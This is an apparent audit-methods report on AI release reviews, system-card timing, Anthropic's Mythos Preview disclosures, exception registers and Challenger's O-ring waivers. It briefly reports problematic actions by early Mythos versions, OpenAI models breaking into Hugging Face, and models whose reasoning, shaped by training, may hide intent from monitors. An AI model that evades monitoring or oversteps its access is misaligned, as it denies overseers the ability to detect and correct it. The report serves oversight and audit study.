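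That explanation could be true. The testers of GPT-4 were probably inventing many of their tests as they went, so six months may be an unfair benchmark for later models. But automation doesn't much speed up studies of whether novices can carry out a laboratory procedure, so an auditor would check whether the shorter reviews had dropped them.

The *New York Times* reported another case in late September 2026. According to the article, which DT Next reprinted, two employees emailed OpenAI's top executives months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. They were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols.

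The reporters saw the messages containing the warning, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards relies on the workers' accounts. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was committed to safety, took reports of problems seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He added that it had slowed some AI development and was strengthening security in research and testing. The quoted parts of his reply do not address the two emails. The article discloses that the *Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright.

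The emails make it harder to accept Jakub Pachocki's explanation that OpenAI had underestimated the model. Executives may have sincerely underestimated it, but if the emails concerned the same tests, somebody had warned them. An auditor would need to know whether the person who decided against monitoring had read the warning. The *Times* does not name the executives who replied. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved.

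### Documents that came after the launch

System card dates are easier to check than reports about testing, because anyone can compare a card's date with the launch date. The table shows the gaps between these dates in the best-known cases.

| Model | First use | Document | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | System card, 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | System card, 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
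| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Model card, 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No separate system card | None to measure |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Model card, 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), staff | 24 February 2026 | System card and risk update, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first outside partners | Several weeks before 7 April 2026 | The same two documents | Less than 42 days |

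The companies gave different reasons for the 2025 delays. OpenAI first released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to subscribers on its most expensive plan. It said then that it had already tested the tool and would publish a system card when it widened access, which it did 23 days later. Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and told TechCrunch that it had run safety tests and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

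Subscribers could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from the first day, however, so the label would not have protected anyone from a serious flaw.

An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would have no separate system card because it was not a frontier model. That may justify a lighter review, but without a published document outsiders cannot tell whether anyone compared the model with an earlier one. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, posted that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see any results until the model card appeared six weeks after the launch.

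Companies now have less freedom to repeat these cases because SB 53 sets a deadline for the report on a new frontier model. Calling the model "experimental" would not postpone that deadline if outsiders could use it for their own work. A developer that called a model "not frontier" would also need to show that it fell outside the law's definition.

Some developers had begun to publish safety documents more promptly before the law took effect. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5 on launch day in August 2025, and Google and xAI did the same with their cards for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 that November. Anthropic wrote in its first Risk Report, in February 2026, that it publishes a system card each time it releases a model.

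### Claude Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company saw signs early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to check a model's *alignment*, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, before making it widely available to staff. The company wanted assurance that the model would not damage its internal systems. The model passed, and an early version went to staff on 24 February 2026.

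The 24-hour review was a new control, as Anthropic had not previously paused a model in this way at that stage. In one day, reviewers could run automated tests and read some of the results, but they could not see how the model behaved over weeks of real work. Anthropic later described problematic actions by early internal versions, and problems in its own safety processes that it found only after staff had used the model. An analysis reproduced in a LessWrong post quotes the company as admitting that it "was not aware of the level of risk" when it first chose to deploy the model internally.

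The two documents of 7 April also concern a somewhat different model. Staff had started with an early version, but Anthropic ran the system card's evaluations on the final version unless it stated otherwise. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that the April results show what the reviewers knew on 24 February.

The date Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to staff has drawn attention because the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect the same day. The new version requires Risk Reports to cover internal models that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published its first Risk Report that month. If the company had wanted to keep Mythos Preview out of the report, it could have raised less suspicion by waiting another day to give the model to staff. The coincidence is weak evidence of bad faith, but it makes the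 hour of each event important.

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company deployed Mythos Preview internally first and then released it to a small set of external customers through a "limited research access program". On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, in which partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation would use the model to find and fix software flaws. It extended access to more than 40 other organisations and published the system card and the risk update the same day. Anthropic said many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

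Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available, because the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws could have helped attackers. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this decision. Anthropic judged the overall risk from misaligned behaviour "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks at Mythos Preview's level of capability, but said the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

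A LessWrong post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argued that these documents came too late. The argument relies on two clauses in version 3.0. The first requires Anthropic, when it "publicly" deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, to publish a discussion of how the model changes the analysis. The second requires the same kind of discussion within 30 days of Anthropic determining that an internal model is risky enough to belong in a Risk Report.

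The author thinks the public deployment argument is the stronger of the two. Anthropic cited that clause in its system card, which suggests the company believed the April release triggered it. But that release was also limited to selected organisations, and the policy does not define "public deployment". The author sees no principled reason why giving access to 40 more organisations should count when earlier access for some of the world's largest technology companies did not.

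Anthropic's own wording slightly supports the author's case that the condition covered the early access. Anthropic paraphrased the condition in the system card as applying "if we release a model", and used the word "released" for the early access in the risk update. However, the policy's actual wording is "publicly deploy", and a small, unannounced programme is not public in the ordinary sense. The author could only guess how Anthropic would defend the earlier access.

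It is less clear that Anthropic missed the 30-day deadline, as the author concedes. The 30 days start when the company determines that the internal model is in scope, which may not be the day staff receive it. A discussion published on 7 April was late if the company made that determination by 7 March, and on time if it did so later or never. The policy did not state how soon after deployment the company had to decide, so a slow decision would have postponed the deadline.

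It is also uncertain whether Mythos Preview was in scope. Any internal model used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" was required to be in scope. Anthropic wrote that staff used the model widely in research, training and security, sometimes without frequent human involvement, but it did not describe this as fully autonomous research. The author guesses that Anthropic would say the model did not meet that condition. Claude Opus 4.6, which the author consulted, concluded that Mythos Preview should probably have been in scope, but the author considers this too confident.

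According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), version 3.1 took effect on 2 April, five days before the documents appeared. An auditor would apply version 3.0 to events in March, and would compare it with version 3.1 before applying it to anything in April.

The early access also means the Californian report was probably due weeks before 7 April, unless the first partners were mainly evaluating the model. The phrase "research access" does not make their purpose clear, so the contracts and the partners' actual use of the model would matter more than the programme's name.

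Anthropic has since reviewed another model, "Model 2", before using it internally. It disclosed the model in August 2026 and does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, Anthropic first deployed the model only in places with better controls. The review before that deployment was much shorter than a full one, consisted mainly of discussions among key staff, and relied largely on evidence from older versions of the model. As with Mythos Preview, an outsider could calculate the 30 days only by knowing when Anthropic decided that Model 2 belonged in a Risk Report.

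### What Anthropic has disclosed about its own lapses

Anthropic has published more of its own lapses than outsiders have found. Its 2024 review of the first version of its policy identified the evaluations that finished three days late and the tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability. ConductAtlas' *Self-Reported RSP Compliance Gaps* (2026), a record in an archive of company policies, includes a third admission, that Anthropic had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one area of risk to establish the "6x scaling buffer" its policy required. This buffer was a safety margin meant to leave room for models to grow before they became dangerous.

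The third admission, about the missing margin, may matter more than the late tests. Three extra days are unlikely to change a result, but a missing margin could leave the company with less warning than it thought it had. An outsider comparing dates would have noticed only the delay.

ConductAtlas, an outside archive, captured Anthropic's page on 11 July 2026 and recorded a hash of the text. If the company later edited its account of the lapses, anyone could compare the versions.

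Anthropic disclosed larger failures in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, which covers events up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the most serious one. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate and test those models. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

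The cause was a flag intended only for internal use, which switched off both the filters and the logging. An auditor checking the filter's logs would have found no problems, because the affected traffic was never logged. A completeness test would have started with a list of every route to a model and checked which ones the filters covered.

When Anthropic discovered the gap, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to search the messages people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate testing by contractors. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but finding it made the company think other gaps of the same kind were more likely.

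This lapse did not make any document late, but Anthropic published its February Risk Report without having considered these platforms. It has now raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". Approvals from those months relied on a safeguard that was partly switched off, but they were not bypasses if nobody who knew of the gap kept quiet about it.

In another failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the biology filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and shut off the access within 90 minutes. A deployment log organised by customer may omit unauthorised users, so an auditor looking for the model's first outside user should check for them as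 well as partners.

Developers have also disclosed problems with the evidence that reviewers rely on. They often read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is hiding something, but if training rewards or penalises that reasoning, the model may learn to write what its trainers want to see. According to thezvi, Anthropic found that it had accidentally exposed several models' reasoning to such rewards and penalties, including in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, compared with 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company believed that this had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

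Anthropic also found that filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data had not worked for several generations of models. The company discovered this after 15 July but still included it in the report. In audit terms, this was a prolonged failure of operating effectiveness, which a review of the filters' design would not have revealed.

Anthropic published the August report before it had dealt with every objection. The company had used its model Mythos 5 to compare a draft with internal messages, documents and code, a check that took 24 minutes. The resulting review criticised one section as more reassuring than the evidence justified, and objected that Anthropic had removed an important incident entirely from the public version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said it would have been worthwhile to address some of them in more detail, given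 more time. It published the criticisms with the report.

No rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, according to The Next Web. A count of known lapses would therefore make Anthropic look worse than a developer that had the same problems and kept them private. But Anthropic chooses what to disclose, so even a long list of admissions may be incomplete, as the missing incident shows.

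### What outsiders cannot infer from the dates

Gaps of the same length can carry very different risks. The table lists 42 days for both Grok 4 and staff use of Mythos Preview. The public could use Grok 4 throughout that period, while only Anthropic's staff and, later, a limited outside group could use Mythos Preview. But staff gave Mythos Preview access to internal systems that no chatbot customer could reach, so the number of users is not enough to determine which case was more dangerous.

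Publishing a system card on launch day also proves little about the review behind it. A company can do this even if its reviewers saw the last results an hour earlier, or if the executive had already promised customers the date. A company can also finish a careful review before launch and take three more weeks to remove sensitive details from the public text. The internal approval date would distinguish these cases, but companies rarely publish it.

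Public dates also omit models that the public does not know about. Until Anthropic disclosed that Model 2 existed, nobody outside the company could have asked whether it had reviewed the model in time.

The table below lists the question that remains open in each case, and the internal record that could answer it.

| Case | Open question | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Did testers drop anything to finish in a week? | The test plan from before that week, compared with the log of completed tests |
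| OpenAI's shorter reviews in 2025 | Did automation save time, or did testers do less? | The list of tests in each review since GPT-4 |
| OpenAI's monitoring emails | Had the person who decided about monitoring seen the warnings? | The full email exchange and the record of that decision |
| Deep research, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 | Had the company finished its review before launch? | The dated approval and the saved versions of the internal report |
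| GPT-4.1 | Did anyone compare it with an earlier model before launch? | A dated note of the comparison and its author |
| Mythos Preview, internal use | When, if ever, did Anthropic decide that the model was in scope? | The dated determination and the messages that led to it |
| Mythos Preview, partners | When did the first partner get access, and for what purpose? | Account logs and the contracts |
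| Anthropic's biology filters | Did anyone know about the flag before April 2026? | The flag's change history and messages that mention it |

Developers could answer some of these questions publicly without revealing anything dangerous. Anthropic did so when it gave the date staff first received Mythos Preview, and critics used that date to argue that the company had missed a deadline. A developer that doesn't publish such a date avoids that criticism, so companies have little reason to publish one unless a law or an auditor requires it.

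## How is a register of exceptions and waivers tested?

An internal auditor who finds a short review can, unlike an outsider, check the exception register to see whether anyone approved it beforehand. This check is reliable only if the register is complete and accurate. Few people have tested such a register at an AI developer, but banks and their supervisors have dealt with a similar problem for years.

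### How banks handle exceptions

Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, which borrowers will repay a loan. Before a bank relies on a model, people who did not build it check that it works, a step known as *validation*. Sometimes the bank wants to use the model before validation is finished.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk management (Federal Reserve letter SR 11-7). The guidance (OCC, 2011) let risk-control staff grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation procedures, subject to other controls such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on the model's use. Banks were also to list any exceptions in their model inventory, with the names of the people responsible and the dates of completed and planned validation work.

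American supervisors replaced that text on 17 April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validation still generally comes before first use, but "an urgent business need" may justify using a model earlier. In that case, the bank should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The passage no longer mentions a deadline. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of law.

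The new guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use them. An auditor of AI releases can therefore adapt the bank guidance but cannot cite it as a requirement.

The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) requires exceptions for model use to be temporary and supported by senior management. It applies to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Exceptions include using a model without approval or validation, using it outside its intended purpose, and continuing to use it when it persistently performs badly.

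So at a British bank an exception can begin long after a model's first use. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a model that the panel approved as a chatbot and a product team later connected to laboratory equipment. Staff who open the register only on launch days would not record this exception.

### What an entry should hold

The invented entry below records the waiver for Heron's biology filter.

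| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement departed from | Safety framework, version 3, section 4: before release, the biology filter must block every known way round it |
| Reason | One way of phrasing requests gets past the filter, and the repair will take until late June |
| Risk assessment | The phrasing worked in 6 of 50 test requests. The panel advised a delay. The chief executive judges the remaining risk acceptable for a small vetted group |
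| Approver and date | Chief executive, 30 May, 4.15 p.m. |
| Conditions | No more than 40 vetted customers. The waiver ends at once if the phrasing becomes public |
| Substitute safeguards | Staff read every conversation about biology within 24 hours |
| Board informed | Safety committee, 30 May, 7.05 p.m. |
| Expiry | 30 June |
| Closure | 24 June: the repaired filter blocked all 50 requests, and the panel's chair checked the results |

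The entry cites the framework version and gives both the panel's advice and the chief executive's view. The conditions contain a number and an event that somebody can check. No one could show that the developer had broken a vaguer condition, such as "limited release with enhanced monitoring".

The developer also needs evidence to close an entry, because an auditor who sees only "closed" on the last line cannot tell whether engineers repaired the filter or someone just edited the register. The developer should keep every earlier version of the entry and record who made each change and when. The 2011 bank guidance called for similar protection for the computer code behind a model.

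A good register also lists requests that the approver refused. The OCC suggested judging validators' influence partly by cases in which a bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of their work. If an approver has agreed to all 30 requests in three years, the auditor should read some of them to check whether they were reasonable.

### Testing the register in both directions

The developer with 40 launches in a year has eight exceptions in its register, each for a different launch. The auditor has to find out whether departures are missing from the register, and whether the eight entries are accurate. The first test starts from the 40 launches, and the second starts from the register entries.

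To find missing entries, the auditor starts from evidence of departures and looks for each one in the register. The auditor first needs a complete list of launches. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a suitable check in which the auditor compares the provider's list of models with its training job logs, code repositories and deployment pipelines, then confirms for a sample that testing took place before release.

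The auditor then looks for signs that a launch departed from the rules:

- launches that failed a date check, such as 29 and 36, neither of which has an entry
- tests that appear in the test plan but not in the log of completed jobs
- tickets in which engineers asked to switch off a check or a filter
- messages containing phrases such as "just this once" or "we'll finish it after launch"
- any use of an emergency account that can publish a model without the usual code.

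The last of these comes from IT auditing. When a live system breaks at night, an engineer may need to change it before the usual approvers are available. IT departments commonly allow such an *emergency change* if a named person approves it quickly, the system logs it, and others review it within a few days. Auditors then check that each emergency change matches a real incident that began before the change, and ask questions if the number of emergencies keeps rising. Similarly, when staff have to use a compromised encryption key, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends that auditors check who used it, when and where, and whether there is a documented justification.

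The emergency replacement that Heron's developer made on a Saturday night should have a register entry, a ticket about the attack with an earlier timestamp, and a review completed the following week.

To check that the entries are accurate, the auditor compares each one with the launch it covers. If 40 customers had access according to the entry, the account records should show no more than 40. If the developer's own biologists are listed as having run the tests, there should be results with their names on them. The launch may also have gone beyond what the entry covers, for instance if the developer gave Heron extra tools after granting the exception.

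Message searches can expose private conversations, and staff who know that auditors read their messages may move sensitive discussions to the phone. It helps to limit the search to work accounts and a few weeks around each launch, and to decide in advance who may read the results and put that rule in writing.

### When the register is empty

An empty register may mean that everyone followed the rules. It may also mean that people agree exceptions verbally, that the rules are too vague for anyone to depart from them, or that nobody knows the register exists. The auditor should investigate an empty register, which is more suspicious the more launches there have been.

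Suppose one launch in five had an exception last year and nothing about the developer has changed. If launches are independent, the chance of 40 launches without an exception is 0.8^40, or about 1 in 7,500. For a small developer with four launches, the chance of an empty register is about 41%, so the auditor would learn very little from it.

The quickest check is to take three or four launches with tight deadlines and ask the testers what they would have done with another week. Their answers will often lead to a test they dropped or shortened, and the auditor can then ask who agreed to that.

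### Estimating how many departures are missing

In the example, the date checks flagged six launches (4, 11, 17, 23, 29 and 36). The first four are also in the register. The register lists eight launches, so the two lists together contain 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 different launches.

A method called *capture-recapture* gives a rough estimate of how many launches are on neither list. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the biologists infer that they marked about half the fish in the lake.

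The register is the first catch here and the date checks are the second. Four of the six launches in the second catch are in the register, which suggests that the register contains about two-thirds of all departures. If its eight entries are two-thirds of the total, the total is 12:

8 × 6 / 4 = 12.

The auditor has found 10, so about two launches with departures may be on neither list.

This estimate is probably too low. The calculation assumes that each departure has the same chance of appearing on a given list, and that appearing on one list doesn't affect a launch's chance of appearing on the other. Someone who hides a bypass breaks both assumptions by keeping it out of the register and making sure the dates look right. If there were 12 ordinary departures and five carefully hidden ones, the two lists would contain the same launches as before, and the auditor would still calculate 12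 instead of 17. The method can estimate how many departures people forgot to record, but not how many they concealed well.

The example has another problem. The date checks flagged launches 11 and 23 by mistake, and their entries in the register concern other matters, so the date checks did not really detect those departures. If the auditor removes both from the second list, it has four launches, of which two are in the register:

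8 × 4 / 2 = 16.

The auditor has still found only 10, so the estimated number missing rises from two to six. The second calculation is better, but its numbers are so small that one more match would reduce the estimated total from 16 to about 11, and one fewer would raise it to 32. An auditor who reports the 16 to the board should describe it as a rough estimate.

The estimate is more useful for deciding how much further to look. Suppose the auditor randomly picks ten of the 30 launches on neither list and examines them thoroughly enough to find any departure. If two of the 30 have one, the chance of finding at least one is 56%, and if six do, it is about 93%. Finding none would therefore be fairly strong evidence against six missing departures but weak evidence against two.

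### Testing whether the exceptions were properly governed

The auditor also tests how the developer granted and managed the exception in each entry. In the example, the rules let the executive in charge of the safety framework approve exceptions or name a deputy to do so. The table shows what the auditor finds.

| Launch | What the exception allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4, new model | Testers could start before the team froze the version, if they repeated the tests afterwards | Passed |
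| 7, staff release | Automated tests could replace a study with human experts | The approver led the launch team |
| 11, update | The developer's staff could run tests that the rules assign to an outside laboratory | Passed |
| 14, update | A fault in the biology filter could stay open for 60 days | The developer has renewed it four times |
| 17, new model | Two outside laboratories could use the model before its approval | Passed |
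| 23, update | A fault in the cyberattack filter could stay open while no more than 500 customers had access | 2,300 customers had access |
| 31, staff release | Monitoring could start 14 days after launch | It started after 47 days |
| 38, safeguards change | The team could leave out one test | The approval came two days after launch |

**Authority and independence.** The approver for launch 7 was a properly designated deputy who also led the team that wanted to launch. The rules did not forbid this, so the auditor reports a weakness in the control's design rather than a bypass. The 2011 bank guidance assigned validation to people with no stake in the outcome and gave control staff the power to grant exceptions.

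Authority can also depend on the reason for a decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve Anthropic's Risk Reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve a report if the argument that other developers' systems already pose similar risks plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. An auditor would therefore have to read the reasoning to determine whether the right people had approved the report.

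**Approval before launch.** Launch 38 passed the date checks because the executive approved the launch on time and one missing test did not make the review unusually short. But the developer approved the exception only after the launch, so the launch was a bypass. It is the third bypass in the example, after launches 29 and 36, and the only one with an entry in the register.

The waiver that let staff use the model in launch 31 without monitoring expired on day 14. Nobody extended it, but staff kept using the model without monitoring for another 33 days. A reminder email may not prevent this, since a busy team can ignore it. A stronger control is for the release tool to withdraw access on the expiry date unless someone with authority acts. That could cut off a service customers depend on, so the developer may prefer to automate this only for its most serious waivers.

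The waiver for launch 23 was valid on the day of the launch, but the developer broke its 500-customer limit when the 501st customer got access. The auditor would check whether someone raised the limit, and who. If an automatic sales process admitted the extra customers, the limit had never been built into the system. If a senior manager who knew about the waiver raised the limit, this may be management override.

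The auditor should count renewals by fault rather than by entry, since a team can close one entry and open a new one for the same problem. At the end of the year, the filter fault in launch 14 had been open for 260 days under a 60-day waiver. Each renewal may have been reasonable, because engineers kept expecting to finish the repair the following month. NASA also repeatedly waived a launch constraint on the space shuttle's booster seals before the Challenger accident.

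The PRA expects banks to consider whether repeated adjustments for the same weakness mean that a model's design is flawed. In safety reviews, many renewals of an exception may point to a fault that the developer is unwilling to pay to fix, or to a rule that nobody can meet. If six teams need the same exception in a year, the developer should probably change the rule openly.

**Reporting to the board.** In the example, management told the board's safety committee that there had been "eight exceptions, all approved". All eight were approved, but the report left out the late approval, the broken limit and the four renewals. It also left out launches 29 and 36, because its author worked from the register. The auditor should compare the report with the results of the completeness test and send the committee the oldest and most serious waivers in full.

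### Measures to track

A board cannot read every entry, so it needs a few figures that show whether the process is getting better or worse.

| Measure | Example developer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Launches with a known departure | 10 of 40 | It rises when staff become more honest |
| Exceptions approved after the fact | 1 of 8 | It omits departures that nobody approved |
| Departures without a valid approval before launch | 3 of 10 | It counts only the departures that the auditor has found |
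| Age of the oldest open waiver | 260 days | A team can restart the clock with a new entry |
| Waivers used past their expiry date | 1 | A last-minute renewal keeps a waiver off the list |
| Exceptions with broken conditions | 1 of 8 | Nobody can break a vague condition |
| Requests refused | Unknown, because the register records only approvals | Staff may ask informally first and drop the request |

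The second and third rows show how much the source of the figures matters. A manager who works only from the register can report that 12.5% of exceptions had a late approval, but 30% of the ten known departures had no valid approval before launch.

The age of the oldest waiver is more informative than the average age. Suppose a developer has one waiver, open for 260 days, and grants four new ones. The average age immediately falls to 52 days, although nobody has repaired anything.

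Developers should be careful about tying bonuses to these figures. If a manager's bonus depends on a low number of exceptions, the easiest way to earn it is to stop recording them. Rewarding the closure of old waivers is safer, as long as someone independent checks the evidence.

### What AI developers publish

No frontier AI developer appears to publish an exception register. The closest public commitment may be in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promises to discuss in each Risk Report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed, even temporarily, from those described in the previous report, and what those cases mean for overall risk. It also promises to review decisions made between reports to deploy riskier models internally, including how it reached those decisions and whether they still look reasonable.

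That would give readers some of what a register contains, but Anthropic decides which cases are "noteworthy", and the policy does not require an approver, an expiry date or a count of renewals. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. A reviewer with access to launch records and messages could run the completeness test as part of that review, though the policy does not specify a method.

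OpenAI's promise to announce any lowering of its requirements in response to a competitor would not cover an ordinary waiver for one launch.

Publishing a full register could help attackers. From the entry for Heron, they would learn that there was a way past the biology filter and roughly how long it would stay open. A developer could instead publish closed entries after engineers had repaired the fault, or release only totals, such as the number of exceptions, the share approved late and the age of the oldest waiver. Outsiders could not use those totals to compare companies unless someone independent had tested each register for completeness, because a developer that recorded fewer of its exceptions would look safer.

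## What happened when NASA kept waiving the O-ring launch constraint before Challenger?

Waiver registers rarely show how people's reasoning changed between renewals, but NASA left an unusually full record of its reasoning. From July 1985 to January 1986, one manager lifted the same formal hold on the space shuttle's boosters for six flights in a row. On the next flight, on 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. A presidential commission led by former Secretary of State William Rogers collected the memos, problem logs and testimony, and most of this section comes from its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

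### The joint and its two seals

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. Workers stacked each one from steel sections, and two rubber O-rings sealed each *field joint* between sections to keep the burning gas inside. The second ring was a backup for the first, and putty was supposed to shield both from the heat. A similar pair of rings sealed the joint at the nozzle, where the exhaust came out. The rings were a little over a quarter of an inch thick, and the designers did not expect hot gas to touch them. Engineers called it *erosion* when gas burned away part of a ring, and *blow-by* when gas got past the first ring before it had sealed. Tests in 1977 had shown that the metal parts of the field joint bent apart as the pressure rose, which could leave the backup ring with nothing to press against.

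Morton Thiokol built the boosters in Utah. Lawrence Mulloy managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Above him, Arnold Aldrich managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston, and Jesse Moore, at NASA headquarters, had the final say on launches.

### The waiver of 1983

NASA graded parts by what would happen if they failed. A part was "Criticality 1" if its failure could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew, and "1R" (R for redundancy) if it also had a backup. In November 1980 NASA rated the field joint 1R, but wrote in the same entry that it did not know whether the backup ring would seal if the first one failed after the motor had reached about 40% of its maximum expected pressure. In December 1982, after further tests, Marshall changed the rating to Criticality 1.

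The programme's rules required most systems to survive a failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a headquarters official, signed it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Aldrich and a colleague told investigators that its purpose was to let that flight go ahead. Weeks denied that the two were connected and said that people in the programme considered the boosters among the least worrying parts of the shuttle.

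NASA required a waiver for every part that fell short of the fail-safe rule, so this one was not unusual. But people still thought of the joint as if it had a backup. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle programme at the time, told the Commission he had assumed that both seals would work except in rare cases when the parts fitted badly. Nobody had written this assumption into the waiver. Staff kept marking the joint 1R, the category for parts with a backup, on problem reports, and one tracking system still listed it that way more than five weeks after the accident.

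### How the acceptable damage grew

Inspectors first found O-ring erosion in November 1981, when a ring in a field joint had lost 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned it at the headquarters review before the next flight.

After O-rings in two joints eroded in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. A ring with 0.095 inches cut away had sealed in a laboratory test, leaving a margin of about 5%. Staff therefore wrote that some erosion was possible on future flights but was no reason to hold a launch. A later test raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches.

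In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far. Gas got past the first ring in two field joints, and for the first time heat reached a backup ring. Thiokol warned that cold made this more likely, but said the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable". Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to a review below headquarters level. By the headquarters review, it had been cut to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

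In June 1985, Thiokol opened a nozzle joint from an April flight. The first O-ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed, and the backup had lost 0.032 inches. In February, staff had projected maximum losses of 0.070 and 0.004 inches, so the loss was more than twice the forecast for the first ring and eight times the forecast for the backup.

### The constraint and its six waivers

A *launch constraint* was a problem serious enough to justify not launching. Under a 1980 Marshall rule, an open problem with a critical part counted as a constraint until staff resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy placed one on the nozzle joint in July 1985. He also had the authority to waive it, and did so for each of the next six flights.

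| Flight | Launch date | What inspectors found on the rings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 51-F | 29 July 1985 | Signs of heat in a nozzle joint |
| 51-I | 27 August 1985 | Erosion in two places in a nozzle joint |
| 51-J | 3 October 1985 | No damage |
| 61-A | 30 October 1985 | Erosion in a nozzle joint, blow-by in two field joints |
| 61-B | 26 November 1985 | Erosion in both nozzle joints, blow-by in one of them |
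| 61-C | 12 January 1986 | Erosion in a nozzle joint and a field joint, blow-by in the other nozzle joint |

Mulloy told the Commission that a constraint obliged his team to present the latest data before each flight and check that the damage was still within their experience. This was weaker than the written rule because it tested whether a repeat of the problem would be tolerable, rather than whether the problem would happen again. Since every damaged ring added to the team's experience, Mulloy's requirement became easier to meet as the problem continued.

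The first waiver relied on a pressure test that staff ran on each joint before launch and a laboratory result showing that rings could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. The backup ring's loss in April was within that limit, but the primary ring's loss exceeded it.

NASA also raised the pressure of the nozzle test from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch. Mulloy reasoned that putty could hide a bad ring at the lower pressure, and that the higher pressure would prove the first ring could seal. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the ring. The Rogers Commission pointed out that by the time Moore heard about this remedy in early July, four nozzle joints had flown after a test at 200 pounds, and all four had eroded.

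The field joint, which later failed on Challenger, had no launch constraint. When Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why, Mulloy said he had not really thought about it. He supposed it was because his team had seen a failure to seal only at the nozzle. Ride replied that if the erosion forecast had been wrong for one joint, the forecast for the other should at least have been suspect.

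### Who knew about the constraint

Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, did not know about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers, according to the Rogers Commission. NASA's rules required project offices to tell the programme manager about launch constraints, but the Commission found no mention of this one in the briefing papers for any flight. The Thiokol officials who testified said they had not known about the constraint either, although company letters cited the number of the problem report that contained it.

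An earlier change had made such gaps more likely. Until 1983, project offices had to report all problems with flight-critical hardware to the programme manager. That year NASA limited the requirement to problems with shared hardware or with the points where different parts of the shuttle met. Marshall sent none of its monthly problem lists from 1984 and 1985 to the programme manager's office.

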